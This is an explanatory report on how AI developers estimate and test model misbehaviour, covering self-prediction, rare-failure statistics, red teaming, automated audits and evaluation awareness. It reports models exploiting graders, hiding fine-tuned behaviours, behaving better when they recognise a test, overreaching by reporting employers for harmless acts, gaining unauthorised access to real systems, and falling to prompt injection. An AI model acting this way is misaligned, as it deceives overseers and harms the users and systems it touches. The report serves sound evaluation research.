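These rates are weak evidence of how often inspection would find a problem in a commercial model. Each test model had a single behaviour, added by a short fine-tuning run, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that such a behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerges gradually during training. But the investigator was a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the tools. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms, since every model had a hidden behaviour and the investigator didn't have to decide whether there was one.

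### Asking the model about itself

Asking a model how it will behave would take much less work than inspecting its code and weights. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can predict their own answers to a given prompt, such as whether the answer would be an even number or what its second character would be. Without special training, models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer.

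GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own behaviour on new datasets rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent after it was trained on 30,000 examples of that behaviour. The training also seemed to give models some knowledge that other models lacked. A trained version of Llama predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o had been trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. But the models did poorly on tasks that involved longer outputs, such as writing a story, and the skill did not carry over to related tasks.

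Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked about behaviour that matters more for safety. They used nine sets of tests, covering such things as giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent. Each set contained many situations, and the models had to predict how often they would show the behaviour in each. Blandfort and Pawar then measured the correlation between predicted and actual rates across the situations, averaged over 12 model configurations from six laboratories:

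| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, given its measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model's forecast, given the same measurements | 0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
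| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the test questions improved predictions, but asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. A developer would usually have learned more by looking at how other models behaved. Frontier models were better at predicting what AI assistants typically do, but not at identifying how they differed from other assistants. When a high rate was harmful, models estimated their own rate an average of 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general.

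Other models' behaviour is a poor guide to a given model's behaviour where models differ most. The two correlated at 0.89 for exploiting flaws in a reward, but at −0.09 in one test of whether agents follow a policy. Self-knowledge would be most useful in a case like the second, yet models' predictions of their own behaviour reached a correlation of only 0.11, even when they were given the test questions. This may be partly because they saw only the start of each task and had to guess how a long interaction would unfold.

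Binder and colleagues also found that models predicted their own behaviour poorly without being trained to do so. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether training could fix this by fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour. They found that the training also changed the behaviour, so a model's predictions partly described its earlier version.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by training models to say how their answers would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were missing. They derived the correct explanations from the model's behaviour before training, and added a second term to the training objective that kept its behaviour close to the original. Some answers still changed. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time on a test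 with hints, 82 per cent on moral judgements of users and 63 per cent on refusals.

Without the second term, the explanations matched the old behaviour better, which agrees with Blandfort and Pawar's result. Training can therefore make some self-reports more accurate, at least for narrow questions about the effect of one part of a prompt. But it can also make them less accurate, as Sheshadri and colleagues showed by training models not to disclose their behaviour. A developer would need to test the behaviour itself to find out which kind of training a model's answers reflect.

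### Why a missing proof does not rule out prediction

It is tempting to conclude that if nobody can prove how a model will behave by reading its files, nobody can predict it either. But a proof and a prediction usually answer different questions. To prove that an agent never deletes files without permission, someone has to rule it out for every possible input. To predict how often it will happen in use, they need only an average over the inputs the agent actually receives:

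P(deletion) = Σₓ p(x) · P(deletion | x)

Here p(x) is the share of sessions with input x. Inputs that almost never occur add almost nothing to the sum, so a forecaster can ignore them and still be right about the overall rate, but just one of them can make the proof fail.

Nobody has proved when Llama will refuse a request, but Ashok and May's probes could often predict whether it would with over 90 per cent accuracy. This accuracy is a statistical estimate, and it can fall if new prompts differ from those used to set the probes' threshold.

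A question about a model's behaviour can be decidable in theory while its answer is hard to predict in practice. The small model that Ye and colleagues fine-tuned is finite, so enough computation could determine its response to every possible prompt. Yet researchers who read its training data did little better than chance at predicting the side effects of the fine-tuning.

The lack of a proof matters most when someone can choose the inputs. Triggers for an undetectable backdoor must be extremely rare in ordinary data, or the backdoored model would behave noticeably differently from a clean one. A forecast of how many ordinary applications the bank's classifier will approve could therefore be accurate even if the classifier has a backdoor. But a customer who has paid for the secret change submits a trigger every time, and the forecast does not protect the bank against that.

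## Black-box tests as samples: rates, confidence and rare failures

A developer can estimate the overall rate of a misbehaviour by running the model on a sample of inputs and counting the bad outputs. This is a black-box test, because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It is the most direct way to predict a rate, but rare failures require very large samples.

### From a test to a rate

The tester first chooses where the inputs come from. If the test consists of polite, complete questions but real users send fragments and pasted error messages, the estimate describes the wrong population. A larger test of the same kind doesn't correct this.

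The model then draws an output for each input, partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models trained to refuse such requests. They first took one answer to each request, always choosing the most probable token, and Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests, and Qwen to 64 per cent.

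Finally, a grader decides which outputs are bad. The grader is often another language model, and it makes mistakes. If the true rate is p, the average reported rate is

reported rate = p · s + (1 − p) · f

where s is the share of bad outputs that the grader catches and f is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. Suppose one output in 100,000 is bad and the grader wrongly flags one good output in 1,000. The reported rate will be about one in 1,000, a hundred times too high. People can check the flagged outputs by hand, but they won't see the bad ones that the grader missed.

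Only the error from random sampling has a simple formula. If k of n independent trials fail, the estimated rate p̂ is k/n, and its standard error is

SE = √(p̂ · (1 − p̂) / n)

With 200 failures in 1,000 trials, the estimated failure rate is 20 per cent and the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 17.5 to 22.5 per cent. For rare failures, the standard error is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so relative precision depends on that number. Ten failures give a standard error of about a third of the estimate. At a true rate of one in 100,000, a tester needs about a million trials, on average, to see ten failures.

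### When no failures turn up

If a test finds no failures, this formula gives a standard error of zero, which is no help. A better approach starts from the probability of a clean test. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, all n trials succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

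(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a developer tests a model on 100,000 turns of conversation and finds no failures, the true failure rate may be very low, but the test can't rule out a rate as high as 3 in 100,000. In a service that handles 100 million turns a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. To show that the rate is below one in 10 million, which would still allow almost ten failures a day, the developer needs about 30 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so the developer needs about 47 million trials in total, with no second failure.

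The cost of testing depends on how long each trial is. A large laboratory could afford thirty million answers of 500 tokens each, which total 15 billion tokens. Thirty million agent sessions of a million tokens each would total 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as were used to pretrain the first Apertus models.

### Trials that are not independent

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but turns in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. If the 100,000 turns came from 5,000 conversations of 20 turns each, the test may contain much less information than it seems to. A common correction is

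effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of turns per conversation and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two turns in the same conversation. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 reduces 100,000 turns to about 34,500. If a conversation either goes wrong on every turn or not at all, ρ is 1 and the effective number is 5,000. The upper bound then rises to 6 in 10,000, or 60,000 bad turns a day in the same service.

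The formula also fails if earlier results influence the trials. A developer who trains the model to fix each failure and repeats the same test will probably see no failures eventually, but by then the training has fitted the model to those inputs, so a valid bound requires new inputs. Stopping the test whenever the results look good causes a similar problem.

Someone who wants a harmful answer may reword a refused request until the model complies, so each new request depends on the model's last reply. A fixed list of questions doesn't reproduce this behaviour, which is one reason developers also deliberately try to make the model fail.

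### What engineers concluded about critical software

Engineers in aircraft and industrial control had already faced this problem. Two papers from 1993 set out how little engineers could prove by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for a first failure to about 114 years.

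Testers usually repair the faults they find, so engineers hoped to predict reliability from the rate of improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rate of one program, which fell from 98 per cent of inputs at the first stage of repair to 0.08 per cent at the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

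Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining faults take longer to find and repairing them brings less improvement. In one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can give confidence that it hasn't.

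Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as measuring the whole system directly. A developer who adds a safety filter to a language model has the same problem. If the model fails once in 10,000 answers and the filter misses one bad answer in 1,000, the combined rate is one in 10 million only if the filter is no worse on the answers this model gets wrong.

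Butler and Finelli thought engineers could either lower the required reliability to a level they can test or give up on measuring it by experiment, and found neither option appealing. Littlewood and Strigini wanted to keep numerical requirements wherever people quantify other risks. They accepted that tests can accurately predict modest levels of reliability when the inputs are statistically representative of use. Test results combined with other evidence, such as the system's structure and the quality of the engineering, can support stronger claims, but not the very strongest.

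In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend designing critical systems so that engineers can verify them mathematically and each reliability model has few interacting parts. Nobody knows how to build a capable language model this way, but the advice could apply to the software around it. For example, an operator might be able to verify a short program that blocks an agent from deleting files outside one folder, even though the agent is too complex to verify.

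These papers concern much lower failure rates than most AI developers try to demonstrate. Language models are also faster to test, because a developer can run many copies at once. This makes it feasible to bound the failure rate at one in 10 million for short answers, but it doesn't make the test inputs representative of real use.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A tester can learn more from a small sample by measuring the probability that each query will produce the behaviour being tested for. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the query's elicitation probability. Queries with elicitation probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in a billion will both almost certainly pass a single trial, but the first is much more dangerous. Much of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities,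 so Jones and colleagues try to forecast how high these will be.

They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then use extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the share S of queries that score above a high value ψ roughly follows

log S(ψ) = a · ψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives a forecast of the highest score among n queries. With each tenfold increase in the number of queries, −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two-thirds:

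| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |

The developer in this example would probably see no failures when testing 1,000 queries with one answer each. But according to the forecast, a deployment with 100,000 queries would probably include a query that causes a failure about once in 60 attempts.

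Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries about each, and used small samples of these to forecast the worst query in larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72 per cent were that close. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

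In most of these experiments, the researchers tested for one fixed harmful sentence because they could calculate its probability without sampling any answers. A real model could give the same instructions in many different words, so in a smaller experiment they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each one for a keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

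The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in use. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test queries from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may start using it in new ways. The forecast also relies on only ten scores, so an unusual sample can change it considerably, and a kind of query missing from the test can't affect it at all. The researchers checked forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, but popular services handle billions of queries.

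### Making rare outputs easier to sample

Forecasts of this kind require the elicitation probability of each query, and measuring a very small probability by ordinary sampling is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations, draw answers from that version, and then correct for the change:

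estimated rate = (1/k) Σᵢ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. The original model gives answer yᵢ with probability p(yᵢ), and the unsafe version gives it with probability q(yᵢ). If a harmful answer is 1,000 times less likely from the original model than from the unsafe version, it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. With 500 answers, Angell and colleagues could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary answers would usually contain no failures. But the unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the two differ too much, a few answers with very large weights can dominate the estimate, so the researchers search for settings that keep the variation in weights low.

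They also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Another model, Grok-3, rewrote 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. When the Phi-4 model was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million. For the most dangerous of the 25 rewordings, which meant much the same thing, it was 19 per cent.

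Angell and colleagues then used 30 per cent of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the worst cases among the rest, and the forecasts were fairly accurate. But the researchers split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The result is good evidence that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but weak evidence that it would work for requests about new subjects.

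Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the rate of rare failures without using an unsafe version of the model. They have the original model write many answers in parallel, and pause at intervals to sort the unfinished answers into groups, for example by the model's activations. They then copy answers in rare groups and drop some from common groups, so that each group continues with about the same number. The answers that continue in a group share its total probability. For example, if the only answer in a group represents 1 per cent of the probability and is replaced by ten copies, each copy represents 0.1 per cent. The estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, although poor grouping makes it less precise. A developer can reuse the same answers if the definition of a failure changes.

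Estimates of very rare events can still be badly wrong. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared several methods on small transformers, using outputs that occur once in every 100,000 to one billion inputs. Methods that searched for inputs that cause the output often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which a developer could mistake for safety. Another method tended to overestimate the rate. The ranking of the methods depended on how heavily the researchers penalised underestimates. A developer who wants to avoid a catastrophe may therefore prefer a method that tends to overestimate, even though it would raise more false alarms.

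These methods use a model's weights or activations, so developers can apply them to their own models, but a customer with only a chat window can't. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason step by step before answering. They describe how to extend the method to longer conversations, which would require simulating the user's replies.

### What a score leaves out

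A failure rate describes a model in a particular setting. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software, noting that an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of risky requests and never to ordinary ones. If 1 per cent of requests to a public chatbot are risky, the model fails on 2 requests in 10,000. If only one in 100,000 requests to a homework tool is risky, the same model fails on 2 requests in 10 million. A developer who has measured the failure rate for each kind of request can recalculate the overall rate for a new mix, but only if the test covered every kind that matters.

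Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that context can also determine whether an output is harmful. A phishing email might remind someone of an urgent deadline and ask them to click on a link. An honest email could contain the same text, because the harm comes from the linked page, which is not part of the model's input. The model would have to refuse to write emails in order to refuse every phishing request. A test that counts malicious text could therefore find no failures in a model that criminals regularly use for phishing.

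They conclude that most defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as filters that scan incoming email. They also recommend that testers find out what new things a model lets attackers do, instead of asking whether it can be misused, since every model can be. This would give other people time to prepare.

Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the way people deploy it. The two positions are compatible on many practical questions. For example, a coding agent's tendency to delete files is partly a property of its weights, but the damage depends on which files the operator lets it access.

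A claim that a model is "99.9 per cent safe" means little unless it comes with the source of the inputs, the system prompt and tools, the sampling settings, the number of answers per input and the grader's error rates. The same model could score 99.9 per cent on homework questions and much lower on requests for malware.

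## Red teaming, automated audits and models that recognise a test

A random sample shows how a model behaves on the inputs its users normally send. Some failures appear only in situations that a sample of practical size will almost never contain, so developers also search for these failures deliberately, which is called red teaming. Both people and other models can do this, and the models can hold thousands of conversations with a new model before its release.

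### What a search adds to sampling

When a red team finds a prompt that makes a model encourage self-harm, the developer learns that this failure exists and can try to fix it. The developer doesn't learn how common the failure is, because the team chose the prompt for causing it and the search doesn't show how often users send anything similar. For example, if a model fails 40 per cent of the time on a certain prompt, and one session in 10 million contains something like it, that prompt adds only 4 failures per 100 million sessions.

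A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the result depends on how good the search was. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has some dangerous behaviour, and that a search would find it with probability d if it were there. If the search finds nothing, the chance becomes

P(behaviour | nothing found) = 0.3 · (1 − d) / (0.3 · (1 − d) + 0.7)

The chance falls to 4 per cent if d is 0.9, but is still 29 per cent if d is 0.05. A truthful report that red teaming found no problem can therefore be much stronger evidence from one developer than from another.

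The value of d depends on who searched, for how long, with which tools, and with how much access to the model. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that test-based safety cases rest on assumptions about the tests' scope and limits, which developers should state and justify. Researchers can estimate d by planting behaviours and searching for them, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, though d may differ for a real flaw.

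Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 shows how much the number of attempts matters. One test measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while operating a computer. Even with safeguards on, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 57 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent for Opus 4.7. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 0.4 per cent would produce the 57 per cent figure, and a tester who stopped after ten attempts would have reported about 4 per cent.

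### Red teaming by people

A human red team needs a defined harm to look for, people who know the subject, access to the model and a standard for judging its answers. Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* describes a process in which experts first probe the model in depth on a topic such as how elections are run. Anthropic uses their findings to design a larger set of automated tests, then uses the results of both to change the model or its safeguards. Finally, it measures whether the changes worked.

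Experts and automated tests do different jobs. Someone who knows election law can notice that a confident answer about postal votes is wrong and follow up with a question nobody had planned. The developer can then use an automated test to try hundreds of different wordings and see how widespread the problem is. Without this second step, the developer might correct the model's answer only for the wording the expert used.

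Outside evaluators can add specialised knowledge and new ways of probing a model, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). But Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become more variable as testers move from a single model to a system with tools, then to several agents working together.

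### Audits in which models play the parts

Automated audits usually involve three models. An auditor plays the user and any tools, the target is the model under test, and a judge grades the conversation. Petri, a program Anthropic released in 2025, works this way. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, such as an agent finding evidence of fraud at work, and the auditor invents the details and starts the conversation. If the target tries to open a file or send an email, the auditor makes up the result, so the target can't do any real damage. The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try a different continuation. The judge then scores the conversation for qualities such as deception and flattery, and people read the most worrying examples.

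Anthropic's first published test used 111 of these descriptions on 14 models. Some models tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing, even when the act was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that the models might be following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm. A fixed list of questions would probably have missed this behaviour, because it developed over many steps as the model explored an invented company.

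Petri can also check a model against a written standard. One outside test divided Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 205 testable rules, and an auditor used them to build scenarios of up to 30 turns. System cards have still reported problems that this testing did not cover, including some that appeared when a model operated a graphical interface and others visible only in its activations.

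Bloom, which Anthropic released later in 2025, measures a single behaviour that the developer describes. The program works out what would count as an example, writes many different scenarios, runs them on the target model and scores the results. It reports the share of conversations in which the behaviour was clearly present. Anthropic tested whether Bloom could distinguish ordinary Claude models from versions whose system prompts told them to behave oddly in one particular way, and it did so in nine of ten cases.

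Bloom's percentage measures how often a behaviour appears in scenarios that a model generated to bring it out. It is useful for comparing two models, or for checking whether a change in training helped. A developer can't multiply it by the number of daily sessions to forecast harm, because users won't bring those scenarios in the same proportions.

In the automated audit of Opus 4.8, other Claude models ran about 2,600 investigation sessions and judged the results. Models from the same company may share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers. The UK's AI Security Institute and Andon Labs ran their own tests with Petri, though on fewer scenarios. Independent testers reduce the problem, but their tests can have the same blind spots if they also use Claude models as judges.

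### A catalogue of strange answers

In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched six open-weight models for unexpected behaviours that a single message could produce, including harmful advice, misinformation and false claims about what the model had done. They work at Transluce, the organisation behind the collection of misleading training data described earlier. One of their search methods gradually changed prompts to bring out a chosen behaviour, and another wrote and tested a very large number of prompts.

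Another model, Gemma 4 31B, judged the answers by working through a list of yes-or-no questions. Automated searches tend to exploit any gap in such a list. Under an early list for self-harm, for example, advice to put ice on the skin counted as harmful. People therefore reviewed what the search had found, and a language model revised the questions until the automated judgements consistently matched theirs.

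The resulting catalogue contains more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour, with over 175,000 transcripts. When a user asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash in English about an ethical dilemma, it answered in Russian. A model called Inkling made a sexual advance in response to a question about cleaning kitchen tiles. In one of the most dangerous examples, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B recommended suicide as an act of love to someone whose medical bills were ruining their family, then gave the number of a crisis line.

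Chowdhury and colleagues also sampled many new answers for each pattern to estimate how often the behaviour occurred. This matters because a search over many prompts will sometimes pick one that produced a bad answer by luck. The rates ranged from about 1 per cent to nearly all answers. They apply to those prompts, and nobody knows how often real users send similar ones.

The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was one of the six models under test, which also adds uncertainty. Human review reduces this problem but may not remove it. Still, many of the prompts are things an ordinary person might write, so developers can use the catalogue to look for specific failures in their own models, particularly if they build on one of the six. Chowdhury and colleagues do not yet know what causes most of the behaviours.

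### Single questions and refusal rates

Many safety tests send one harmful request and count how often the model refuses. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, so the test must show whether the answer made harm more likely and how severe that harm would be.

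A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on refusal rate, but it would also turn away people in a crisis. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic as calling such a refusal "itself, a failure". In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests but leave out operational details that would enable harm. It recommends measuring unnecessary refusals alongside harmful answers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a public index that measures both, combining four existing tests with a new one that checks whether models keep refusing under pressure.

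The Opus 4.8 system card has an example of why a test of social bias should measure accuracy as well as bias, since the bias score alone can miss a problem. The model's bias scores on a standard test were close to zero, but its accuracy on questions that the text clearly answered had fallen to 72 per cent, from 88 and then 81 per cent in earlier versions. When it got one of these questions wrong, it almost always replied that the answer could not be determined.

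Single-question tests also miss conversations that become harmful gradually. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a user who claims to be helping a widowed relative find a partner. Each question seems harmless, but the whole conversation suggests a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having another model simulate the user, so that each message can respond to the tested model's last answer. It also recommends failing the tested model if any answer is inappropriate.

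Under this rule, longer conversations fail more often even if the model doesn't get worse as they continue. If it fails each turn independently with probability p, the probability that a conversation of K turns fails is

P(conversation fails) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If earlier turns had no effect on later ones, a model that fails 1 per cent of turns would fail 6.8 per cent of seven-turn conversations. A measured rate well above this suggests that earlier turns make later failures more likely. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test for chatbots that play a friend or partner, allows this comparison because it generates 1,300 separate conversations at each of four lengths, from one turn to seven. The simulated user is given a harmful behaviour to elicit, but the companion model receives only its character description, the conversation so far and a fixed cue to reply.

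Testing models with conversations instead of single messages can change which one looks safest. Cisco tested 15 closed models from five companies both ways. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded between 2.19 and 64.91 per cent of the time with a single message, and between 7.89 and 88.30 per cent over several turns. The two tests ranked the models differently. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but a simple bias towards high failure rates wouldn't explain the change in order.

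Conversations cost more to run than single prompts, so testers usually have fewer of them. Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn ones. By the rule of three, even 100 independent conversations without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 3 per cent. That is enough to detect a common problem or a large improvement over the previous model, but too few to establish that a serious failure is rare.

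Automated graders add their own errors. According to Kumari, Anthropic warns that these graders may favour longer answers or models from the same developer, and may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. Qwen's reply about the medical bills could mislead such a grader because it ends with sensible advice about getting help. Anthropic therefore recommends comparing graders with human experts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says the company uses its models to grade pre-release conversations and adds human review.

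### The elicitation gap

Capability tests can also make a model look safer than it is. If a model fails a hacking test, it may lack the skill, or the tester may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. The difference between what a test brings out and what the model could do with better methods is called the elicitation gap. If E is the set of methods the tester has tried, then

best measured score = max over methods in E ≤ what the model can do

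apart from random error. Adding a better prompt, more tools, more attempts or fine-tuning can raise the score, so a low score shows only that the methods tried so far didn't bring out the ability.

Thinking mode, for example, adds up to 20 points to the small Apertus 1.5 model's results in mathematical reasoning, so a tester who left it off would underestimate the model. A 20-point gap on a test of hacking or biology could change a decision about release.

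A high score needs checking too. A tester who tries 50 prompts and reports the best result may have picked one that did well by chance, so the tester should try that prompt on new questions. The model may also have seen the answers in training or found them in the test environment. These problems can inflate a score, but a low score may still underestimate the model's ability.

Anthropic has acknowledged that some of its earlier evaluations lacked basic methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts, though it believed that this made little difference to the results. The surest way to check is to test the model with stronger methods, including fine-tuning on similar tasks. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends setting the threshold for action below the level that would be dangerous, to allow for poor elicitation and for methods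 that people discover after the test. This buffer is especially important for open-weight models, because anyone can continue to fine-tune them after release.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. "Evaluation awareness" can mean either this ability or the model's recognition of a particular test. Researchers can measure it by asking the model to distinguish tests from real use, counting how often its written reasoning mentions a test, or looking for signs of recognition in its activations.

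AISI used the first two methods on Opus 4.8. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* explains that its tests simulate how a model might behave when an AI company uses it for safety work. The system card reports these results:

| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at telling tests from real use, when asked | 68% | 79% |
| Mentioned a test without being asked, sabotage evaluation | 21.7% | 26.3% |
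| Mentioned a test without being asked, continuation evaluation | 3.4% | 1.2% |

The model became better at recognising tests, but it mentioned them more often in one evaluation and less often in the other. Neither measure shows how often recognition affects behaviour. A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and a model may recognise a test without writing about it.

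Training can greatly increase how often models mention tests in their written reasoning. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, September 2025) reported a rise from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. Some of this rise could reflect a greater tendency to write such thoughts down.

Anthropic examined the training of Opus 4.8 and found a difference between the model's written reasoning and its activations. In about 0.1 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes, the model wrote about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. A tool that translates activations into words found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, and signs that it was thinking about exploiting a grader in about 0.5 per cent.

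The 0.1 and 0.5 per cent figures are the more useful comparison, because merely knowing about a grader is often harmless. They are still not directly comparable, because the 0.5 per cent figure depends on how researchers prompt the tool and includes cases that Anthropic considers benign. Reading the model's reasoning misses most of this behaviour if the tool is accurate, but if it isn't, developers have a less reliable way to check for recognition that the model doesn't write down.

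A simple calculation shows why recognition matters. Let a be the share of test scenarios that the model recognises, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those, and r₂ its rate in the rest:

measured rate = a · r₁ + (1 − a) · r₂

Suppose the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 2 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate is 1 per cent. If it recognises 95 per cent of them, the measured rate is 0.1 per cent, although the rate in real use may still be 2 per cent. A new model could therefore look ten times safer only because it is better at recognising tests.

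### Changing a model's awareness

To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to alter that recognition and keep the rest of the test the same. They can make the scenario more or less realistic, change what the model writes about being tested in its reasoning, or alter its activations. Apollo and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of a test than when they were not. Good behaviour in such tests therefore depended partly on the models recognising them.

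Anthropic altered the activations of Opus 4.8 to suppress its awareness of being tested, and saw moderate increases in cooperation with misuse, unprompted deception, omission of important information, and reasoning that didn't match the model's answer. Anthropic thinks the model may be modestly more honest and thorough when it is aware of being tested. It considers the immediate risk low because these tendencies did not lead to more misaligned outward behaviour.

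That interpretation weakens the case for trusting the tests. If recognising a test makes the model more honest, it may be less honest in use than in testing. Anthropic's argument about outward behaviour also depends on its other tests revealing any important difference, but a model could pass those tests because it recognised them too. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its developers say it measures.

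As a control, Anthropic also suppressed activation patterns that should have had nothing to do with testing. Suppressing one of these reduced mentions of a test about as much as suppressing the awareness patterns did. Some of the changes may therefore have come from disturbing the activations, whether or not the model recognised a test. This weakens the evidence that awareness improved behaviour and makes the experiment less useful for showing how the model would behave without awareness.

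This evidence suggests that Anthropic's overall judgement, that the risk from misalignment is "very low", is more confident than these tests alone can support, though it does not show that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models had been told that they were in a simulation but gained unauthorised access to real systems.

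### Deliberate underperformance

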